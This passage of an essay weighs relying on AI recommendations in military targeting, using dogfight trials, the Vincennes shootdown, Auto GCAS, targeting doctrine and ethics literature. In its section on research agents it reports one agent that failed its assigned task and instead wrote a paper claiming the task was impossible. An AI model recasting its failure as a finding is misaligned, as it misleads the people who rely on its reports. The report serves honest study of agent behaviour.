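The tests still differed greatly from combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The first gap began to close in April 2026, when an agent steered the aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, though this is the company's own count of successes with its own sensor.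 That same month, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun on another group of modified F-16s by July.

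People have therefore directed this search at many points, from training to the order of the test flights. The developers could not watch billions of simulated dogfights one by one, so they looked at results between runs and changed what came next. Many of the limits they set specify what the aircraft must not do, such as break up in the air, and leave the agent to work out how to fight.

### What research agents did on their own

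Research is more like planning a military campaign than fighting a dogfight, because there is no win or loss to measure it by. In 2026 there is some direct evidence of how software agents handle research with little human direction.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and computers for its experiments. The testers fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the research. The original authors then graded the results as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

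The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every technical fault they met. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious aims because of small, weak tests, and neither ever started again from scratch. AI reviewers read each draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Criticism alone evidently wasn't enough, and somebody with the authority to order a fresh start might have helped more.

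One of the agents was supposed to design a detector for new data that differ from a model's training data. After its first attempts failed, it instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that their own instructions contributed, because they had required a paper and given the agent no way to report failure. If so, this was a small error in the goal that someone reading the agent's log on the second day could have corrected. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for hidden or misrepresented results and found nothing significant in the final papers, so this failure, unlike the substation plan, did not involve exploiting the score.

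This is early evidence from two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, but newer models may do better. Most importantly for this argument, no agent in the experiment worked under continuous human direction, so the results show that these agents did badly alone, but not how much direction would have helped.

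The AI companies describe a similar division of labour in their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities". In a post of the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both companies measured their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People can still choose what the work is for when a model leads more of it, and the rising share doesn't show whether the work got better or worse as people led less of it.

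### Whether direction brings prejudice back

An obvious objection is that people will direct a search towards what they already believe. In the dogfights, for example, the winning agent made head-on attacks that the Center for Public Integrity described as "unimaginable for human pilots". Banger told Aviation Week that training rules build habits and that he might not be comfortable taking such a shot himself, but that in real combat he would love an autonomous aircraft to take it. An instructor who rejected whatever looked reckless during the agent's training could have rejected the winning tactic.

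DeMay and colleagues describe the same problem with reward shaping, in which developers reward moves that experts consider good, often to speed up learning. This limits the agent's ability to find the best way to fight, because the developers have already specified part of the answer. It also tends to encourage behaviour that nobody intended. Clumsy direction can therefore introduce both the experts' prejudices and new loopholes.

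Other kinds of direction interfere less. DeMay and colleagues also used curriculum learning, in which the agent practises on easier versions of the task that the developers gradually make more like the real one. The developers choose the exercises, but the agent still has to discover how to win. A limit on structural load is similar, since it rules out only manoeuvres that would break the aircraft.

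A staff could apply the same principle to plans by requiring anyone who objects to a plan to name a specific drawback. "It cuts off the town's water" would count as an objection, but "we don't fight like that" would not. The staff would include the drawback in the scoring and continue the search, keeping a strange plan if it still ranked first. Some prejudice would still get through, because an officer can usually find a drawback in a plan she dislikes. The rule would also exclude some good judgement, because experienced people are sometimes right before they can explain why.

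Searches without human direction can also be biased. The research agents discarded their most ambitious ideas early, although no expert told them to. Their first ideas resembled the experts', perhaps because language models learn from what people have written. A language model that proposes military plans starts from other people's plans, whereas AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves. Studies of people working with machines have found larger gains in creating things than in choosing between them, which is some reason to put human effort into the search itself.

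### Whether the finished design shows the error

The two views differ mainly over whether a mistake in the goal will be visible in the finished design. Anyone watching a replay of the AlphaDogfight final, for example, could see the aircraft passing too close to each other, and engineers can calculate whether a manoeuvre would overload a wing. When a mistake is visible, people can leave the search alone, inspect the result, correct the goal and run it again. If a run takes an hour, this is hardly different from directing the search throughout.

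Other mistakes are not visible in the finished plan. The substation plan, for example, does not mention the pumps, and a plan that succeeds only because the simulated enemy never escalates looks the same on paper as a sound one. To find the error, a reviewer would have to think of something missing from both the plan and the score, and people who helped write the score are likely to overlook the same thing when they read the plan. Seeing a series of plans move towards power stations may prompt a reviewer to ask what has been left out.

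Researchers could measure this by leaving a known drawback out of the goal, showing some officers only the finished plan and others the search as it developed, and counting how many in each group noticed the omission. The agents' papers are weaker evidence, but they suggest that much depends on how well the person checking knows the problem. The experts who graded the papers had spent months on the same questions and could see what was wrong from the finished text. An officer who receives a plan an hour before the deadline will usually have studied the problem for far less time.

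## The case for relying on machine recommendations in war

An officer who knows a problem well may still judge it badly after two nights without sleep, or with an unknown aircraft closing on the ship. Frightened, tired people misread instruments, fixate on one danger and miss another, and see what they expected to see. In war these mistakes kill people. Supporters of machine recommendations argue that if tests show software makes fewer of these mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the task, a commander who keeps overruling it is causing avoidable deaths.

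Software can be far from perfect and still be worth following. Suppose it identifies 95 aircraft in 100 correctly and a ship's exhausted watch team identifies 85. If the team overrules the software whenever the two disagree, it will misidentify 15 aircraft in every 100, as it would without the software. Following the software would reduce that to 5.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of this argument since the late 2000s. He argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he did not claim that the robots of the time were ready. He was writing about armed robots rather than systems that advise people. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It does not panic or act out of revenge, and it can quickly combine data from many sensors. Arkin also proposed an "ethical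 governor", a component that would block any attack that broke the rules programmed into it.

Much of this applies to software that only gives advice, but the point about self-preservation applies less. An uncrewed robot can wait because nobody aboard will die if it waits too long. Software that advises the captain of a crewed ship must account for the crew's lives, so it cannot recommend waiting as freely.

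### Why people abandon a better forecaster

There is much evidence from outside war that formulas predict better than people, and that people often ignore them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments, with 2,367 participants in all, to find out why people still choose the human.

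In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They used real applications to predict how well past students had done, as a percentile of the class, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and the last skipped this step.
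2. Everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar, and the choice applied to all ten.
3. Everyone made the ten forecasts anyway, so the researchers could work out what each choice would have earned.

Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Neither was very accurate. The model missed by about 22 percentiles and people by about 27. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

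Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts, and the model did better for 610 of them. In all four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had seen both were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. When the first group was limited to people who had seen the model do better, the difference was statistically significant in three of the four. The pattern also held when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

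Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, a model estimated where each of the 50 US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to get 30 ranks exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got about two. An armed force could tell its officers a system's error rate before they see its first error, though Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether that helps.

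One conspicuous mistake by a machine could send a whole targeting staff back to a slower and less accurate method. Expertise may not prevent this, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) also cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did use them made fewer errors, though the survey can't show that the algorithms were the reason.

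The experiments differed greatly from war. Participants were not in danger or short of time, and they had to choose one forecaster for the whole round, whereas an officer can usually accept one recommendation and reject the next. The effect could also be modest. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

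People are not always averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. They interpret earlier work as showing that people mistrust algorithms in matters of taste, such as books and jokes, and after seeing one make a mistake. Officers who use a system every day will eventually see it make a mistake, and may then trust it less.

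### What the Vincennes' computers recorded

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. Arkin cites the case as an example of how stress affects human judgement. The incident is unusually well documented because the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, kept a recording. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared that recording with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

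The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport to which Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. Its route to Dubai led towards the ship. American intelligence had warned of possible attacks that weekend. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the consoles. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

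| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at about the time of launch | 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Type of aircraft | No reading | F-14 |

The identification signals are an aircraft's automatic replies to a radio query. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. A Mode II reply appeared on the indicator of one operator, who had selected the airliner as it took off. The indicator kept querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that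 label on the ship's large display.

The reports of a dive are harder to explain. One operator kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was yelling, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own screen. He later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large displays that Rogers relied on could not show altitude as it changed. Another officer noticed the climb, jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

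Medical officers whom Fogarty consulted thought that the operator had unconsciously made the data fit an attack he already believed was under way, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The public heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time headlined its story *Blaming Men, Not Machines*.

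Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The investigation doesn't support that. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked. Operators chose the labels "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The recorded climb and Mode III code fitted an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had used every identification mode and sometimes followed airline routes. Aegis had made no identification for the crew to reject. The crew believed colleagues who misreported what Aegis displayed; they did not distrust the system itself.

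The investigation does support the narrower claim that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system's data alone. That was Fogarty's opinion, but the senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the correct altitude would probably not have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship and had not answered. If Crowe was right, software that followed the same rules of engagement might also have recommended firing.

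The case is therefore better evidence for showing commanders the instrument readings directly than for letting software decide. People under less pressure were able to read the situation correctly. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away and not fighting the gunboats, also tracked the airliner. Two of its operators took it for a regular pilgrim flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat to his ship.

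### A system that takes the controls

The US Air Force lets a machine make one life-and-death decision. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged fighters into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system starts a recovery at the last instant before a collision would become unavoidable. It doesn't wait for the pilot's approval, because the pilot may be unconscious.

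The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The counts probably differ mainly because they stop at different dates. Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly working aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory believes the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

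Calling an event a "save" means judging what would otherwise have happened, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee pilot from an allied country who also passed out. While unconscious, these pilots could not have made a better decision than the software.

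The balance of harms also supports relying on the system. If a needless pull-up is a hundredth as bad as a crash, it is worth pulling up whenever a crash is more than about 1 per cent likely. The designers were much stricter. One of their rules, according to Air Combat Command, is that the system should activate only when it must to prevent a collision. Repeated needless pull-ups could get a pilot killed in a dogfight, and pilots would probably stop trusting a system that kept interrupting them.

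Auto GCAS shows that it can be reasonable to give a machine real authority over life and death in a military aircraft. But it has three advantages that a program judging whether a truck carries rockets or vegetables lacks: pilots and designers agree that the aircraft should not hit the ground, the terrain does not move, and every failure leaves wreckage that investigators can examine.

### The argument from speed

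A second argument for relying on machines is that they are faster, which would matter even if they were no more accurate than people. Officers often describe combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, an idea from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage, because the enemy is still reacting to a situation that no longer exists. As software speeds up the observing and sorting, human approval takes up a growing share of the time. According to this argument, if only one side drops that step, the other may lose even if each of its decisions is better.

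The gains in speed so far are large. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Lyngaas's May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the retired general Michael Kurilla as saying that the system his command built for strikes on Iran could handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more.

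A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself make human review impossible, because officers can check targets in parallel. If each target took one officer ten minutes to check, the day's targets would need about 167 hours of work, or seven officers on duty around the clock. A serious check might take hours and need far more people. Lyngaas reports that more data did create a need for more people to review and approve targets.

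The argument is much stronger in defence than in attack. When a missile is 30 seconds away, the enemy has set the deadline, and a crew that stops to discuss each interception may not survive. A staff planning to bomb a warehouse mostly sets its own deadline. It gains something from a faster campaign, but it can usually spend another hour on one building. Attacking a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes falls between these cases.

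Faster machines can also give people more time to think. Crowe made this point about Aegis, whose long-range radar detects aircraft sooner and so gives operators longer to gather and judge information. The ship off Bandar Abbas was so close to the airport that it lost most of this advantage.

A high rate of strikes does not show how many were correct. In February 2026 American forces struck an elementary school in Iran, and Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. When Lyngaas wrote, the Pentagon was still investigating and it was unclear whether AI was involved.

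### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The argument from speed now appears in American doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported that a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

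The same writers warn that the armed forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". They say commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use, and they call for clear ethical guidelines but do not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

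These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the official was describing the present and the chapter a possible future. But the word "critical" is open to interpretation. Monitoring is also a much weaker safeguard than approval, because a person who must approve an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, while a person who monitors has to notice the mistake and intervene in time. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, currently Directive 3000.09, so the rules behind the official's assurance were due to change.

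Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped more AI would help prevent mistakes. Software could, for example, compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This kind of reliance is easier to defend than following a recommendation to strike, because a correct warning may prevent a strike on a school and a mistaken one usually takes staff only a few minutes to check.

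### When the enemy changes the conditions

The main objection to relying on machines in war is that a measured advantage holds only under the conditions of the test, and an enemy has good reason to change those conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues drew the later applicants from the same pool as the earlier ones, and no applicant was trying to pass as someone else, so a model that had outperformed people on the earlier applicants would probably do so again.

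Some military pilots in the Persian Gulf may have been trying to pass as airliners. According to the US Department of Defense investigation, Iraqi aircraft had followed civilian air routes on their way to attack ships, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used those routes too. Suppose a program learns that aircraft on these routes with civilian codes are harmless, and in tests it catches 95 attackers out of 100. The enemy then disguises 60 of its next 100 attackers as airliners. If the program misses all 60 and still catches 95 per cent of the rest, it catches only 38. It still identifies real airliners as well as before, so staff who check only for false alarms won't notice that it is missing more attackers.

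Supporters can reply that enemies deceive people too. The crew of the Vincennes had their own expectations about how airliners behave, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its route. A fair comparison would test both the software and the people after conditions have changed, and the software may still perform better. This is a good reply, but supporters who make it accept that the old test no longer settles which is more reliable.

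Identical software on two ships would also tend to make the same mistake with the same data, whereas human crews can disagree. The crews of the Vincennes and the Sides tracked the same aircraft and reached different conclusions. An enemy who finds a disguise that works against one copy of the software can use it against the whole fleet. Mistakes can also happen without an enemy's help. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

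To address the problem of disguise, Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. Armed forces could test software in the same way, with a team paid to fool it and human crews facing the same tricks for comparison. If the software still beat the crews, the armed forces would have a much stronger reason to rely on it. However, the testers would miss some tricks, and a commander would also need to know how soon anyone would notice that the software had started to fail. Errors in bombing could go unnoticed because the staff may never learn who was in the building.

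## The case for keeping the decision with a person

Some people would want an officer to decide whom to attack even if tests showed that software makes fewer mistakes. They think that somebody must be able to answer for a wrongful death, and that nobody should die on a machine's judgement alone. Others worry that officers might forget how to make such decisions if they stopped making them.

Most of these writers had autonomous weapons in mind. Their arguments apply less clearly to a decision-support system, because an officer has to accept its recommendation before it harms anyone. Whether they apply depends on what the officer knows when she approves the recommendation and what she can do with that knowledge.

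### Who answers for a wrongful death

People customarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for the harm it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this custom breaks down when machines learn. He thought that nobody could predict a learning machine's behaviour, even in principle, and that it was unfair to hold makers and operators responsible for behaviour they could not have predicted. In his view, society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

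Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should stand trial. He rejects each of the candidates:

- The programmers built the aircraft to choose for itself. If they warned the army that it might choose badly, the army accepted the risk.
- The commanding officer would answer for a shell that missed. But the more freely the aircraft picks its own targets, the less fair it is to treat its choices as the officer's.
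- The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any sense that matters.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument needs an aircraft independent enough to excuse its commander but not independent enough to be blamed itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published his paper, denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. A critic can argue that if the aircraft makes no real decisions, then the people who built, tested and launched it made every real decision about the attack.

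Matthias's premise about prediction also looks too strong given ordinary military practice. A gunner cannot predict where any one shell will land, but an officer who shells a crowded town is still responsible for the houses hit, because he knew roughly how widely the shells would scatter. Likewise, if one target nomination in ten was wrong in testing, a commander who approves 100 of them can expect about ten mistakes and has chosen to accept them, even though he doesn't know which nominations are wrong.

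This reply works as long as the error rate from the tests still holds. If the enemy has changed its behaviour since then, the commander is relying on an error rate that no longer applies. Somebody may still be at fault for not checking, but if nobody could have noticed the change, there is a real gap in responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act of war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing, such as a general, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons did, including things she could not foresee. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

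This is probably the most practical reply, because a general who expects to face a court will want to see the test results before she signs. It settles who is liable, but it does not make her guilty of anything. If she took every reasonable precaution, she is like someone who agreed to pay a stranger's debt.

When software only recommends targets, there seems to be no gap in responsibility, because an officer approves every strike. Matthias's worry about unpredictability is also weaker here, because the officer doesn't need to predict the software's recommendations if she can recognise a bad one. If she can't, her approval alone doesn't make it fair to blame her for the software's error.

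### What the targeted person is owed

Peter Asaro makes a different argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), based on people's right not to be killed arbitrarily. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless someone who understands what a life is worth has considered the reasons for and against it and decided that it is justified. A machine can match a pattern or apply a rule, but it does not understand what a life is worth, so its killings would be arbitrary even if a careful officer would have chosen the same targets. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised similar concerns in a 2013 report and called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons.

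Critics reply that a soldier who is killed loses just as much whether a lieutenant or a program chose him as the target. They also argue that if the program is more accurate, an army that insists on human decisions out of respect for civilians will kill more civilians than one that relies on the program.

Many accepted weapons also fail Asaro's test. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to show respect for enemy combatants or even show disrespect. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this distinction illusory. A gun crew that shells a wood knows nothing about the individual soldiers in it, and nobody considers the person who steps on a mine.

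Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that it never depended on making the victim better off. If a formula convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, many of us would still want the accused to have a hearing. But the accused can speak in his own defence at a hearing, and the target of an air strike cannot, even when a person selects him. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower requirement that someone consider the case and be able to explain the decision afterwards. This does not help the man who is killed, but it at least allows his widow to question a person who had reasons for the decision.

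Asaro's argument is most persuasive when a military staff selects an individual from data on his habits, because there is a file that somebody could read. It is weakest for a ship's defences against missiles, where there is often no person to consider. The argument also requires much more than approval. An officer who spends ten seconds on a name has hardly considered whether that person should die, so anyone who accepts the argument should object to that approval almost as strongly as to an autonomous weapon.

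### Whether officers lose the skill

Shannon Vallor's worry in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) is about the people who decide. Machine tools once made the hand skills of machinists less valuable, and she thinks that information technology could do something similar to moral skills. Automated weapons are one of her examples. The process would go roughly like this:

1. People learn to judge hard cases by handling many of them, seeing what happens and hearing from more experienced colleagues.
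2. Software takes over the cases, or the difficult part of them.
3. Serving officers get less practice, and new officers never get the practice in the first place.
4. When the software fails or meets something unfamiliar, the officer who is supposed to correct it no longer knows how.

If this is right, armed forces cannot keep a person in charge simply by keeping her in the post. An officer who builds three target files a week builds about 300 in two years. If she reviews the software's files instead, she may see 300 in a month, but she is practising a different task. She does not have to find the information for each file herself, so she rarely has to ask what is missing from it.

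The natural reply is to train people. Pilots use simulators to keep up skills they rarely use, and armed forces already rehearse decisions that most soldiers will never face. A targeting staff could set aside one case in 20, hide the software's recommendation, and have an officer build the file herself before reviewing it with a senior colleague. Vallor's view allows for this, since she thinks technology could also improve moral skills if people designed it to.

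Training would probably preserve much of officers' ability to judge targets without software, but exercises lack the life-and-death stakes of real decisions, and commanders who are short of staff tend to cut practice early. Over time, there may also be fewer people able to teach the skill. Today's senior officers learned to judge targets without such software, but in 20 years their successors may have learned the job by approving its recommendations.

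Vallor's argument is a prediction that nobody has tested well. Moral skill is hard to measure, and few armed forces would have a record of how well their officers judged targets before the software arrived.

### Two conditions for control

These arguments support a demand that campaigners at the British organisation Article 36 made popular from 2013, for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase caught on partly because it was vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a philosophical theory in which people are responsible for an act if it comes from their own way of deciding and if that way of deciding responds to reasons. They propose two conditions:

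- Tracking: the system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it should be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

In this invented case, software nominates a man in a white van as a target because he visits eight addresses every morning, and suspected fighters use five of them. The screen shows a major his route and a score of 92 out of 100, and she has four minutes to decide. She approves the nomination, and a missile kills the man, who had been visiting the addresses to deliver bread.

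The tracking condition requires a decision to respond to the reasons that matter. The man was a civilian, which was an overwhelming reason not to attack him. But a fighter who drove the same route would have received the same score, and the major would have approved that attack too, since she saw only what the software showed her. Her decision therefore did not respond to his being a civilian, and the tracking condition was not met even though a person was in the loop.

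The army could fix this by having the software check whether the van stopped at a bakery first, or by giving the major time to ask a drone crew to watch the van for a morning. Either change would make the outcome depend on who the man was, because the condition applies to the people, the software and the procedure together.

Human control in this sense therefore does not always require a person in the loop. The Air Force's automatic collision-avoidance system pulls an F-16 up without the pilot's input, yet it tracks the pilot's reasons well because he does not want to hit the ground. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account thus offers only partial support to those who want an officer to approve every strike.

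To apply the tracing condition, we have to ask what each person knew. Suppose an engineer noticed in testing that the software gave high scores to delivery drivers and reported it, but the report never reached the major's unit.

| Person | Understood the weakness | Understood that they might have to answer for such a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | Yes | No |
| Commander who chose the minimum score | No | Only in general terms |
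| Major who approved the strike | No | Yes |

Tracing also fails, because different people in the chain met each half of the condition and nobody met both. Sending the engineer's report to the major would have helped with tracing, but much less with tracking if she still had four minutes and no other source of information.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control are useful because they show what to repair, but they include no threshold at which control becomes meaningful. Software that tells bakers from fighters nine times in ten tracks the relevant reason better than software that never does, but it may still fall short of meaningful control. The conditions also leave open which reasons are relevant when a commander, his lawyer and the townspeople disagree.

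### The moral crumple zone

After the strike, an investigator would find a log entry with the major's name and the time of her approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

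One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve was shut. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel was misleading.

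If the army disciplines the major and leaves the software unchanged, the next officer will get the same score for the next bread van. This is unfair to the major and removes the pressure to find the fault, because the manufacturer can truthfully say that a person made the final decision.

Responsibility gaps, in which nobody takes the blame for a harm, and moral crumple zones, in which somebody does, can both arise because no one person had enough knowledge and power to prevent the harm. An army that responds to a responsibility gap by putting a junior officer's name on every strike may only create a moral crumple zone. The general who signs a "blank check" is in a better position than the major, because she volunteered and can take the software out of service.

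Some operators do deserve the blame. If the major had an hour to watch live video of the van but approved the strike without looking, the mistake would be largely hers. An investigator should find out what information and time she had, and whether she could refuse. An officer who must justify every refusal to an impatient superior, but never an approval, has less power to refuse than the procedure formally gives her.

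The Vincennes is a mixed case by this standard. The crew deserved some of the blame because their own screens showed the correct altitude, but somebody else had designed the large displays that left it out.

### What the official texts require

None of the main official texts would clearly have prevented the strike on the van. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The US government told other states in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. This flexibility is sensible, since missile defence allows far less time than a planned air strike, but it leaves the department to decide what is appropriate in each case.

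"Judgment" is also a weaker requirement than "control". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The major's software is not a weapon, so the Directive does not cover it, and a person approved the missile she sent. The difference between the two words will matter more if the department adopts the fully autonomous systems that its April 2026 targeting doctrine allows for.

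The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy would do more for the baker. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including software that gives advice. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. An army that never told the major about delivery drivers has arguably broken this commitment. However, the Declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

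The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Two years later, states could agree only to recognise those principles and keep talking, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The principle does not specify who is responsible or how much that person must know, so a government could point to the major and claim to have followed it.

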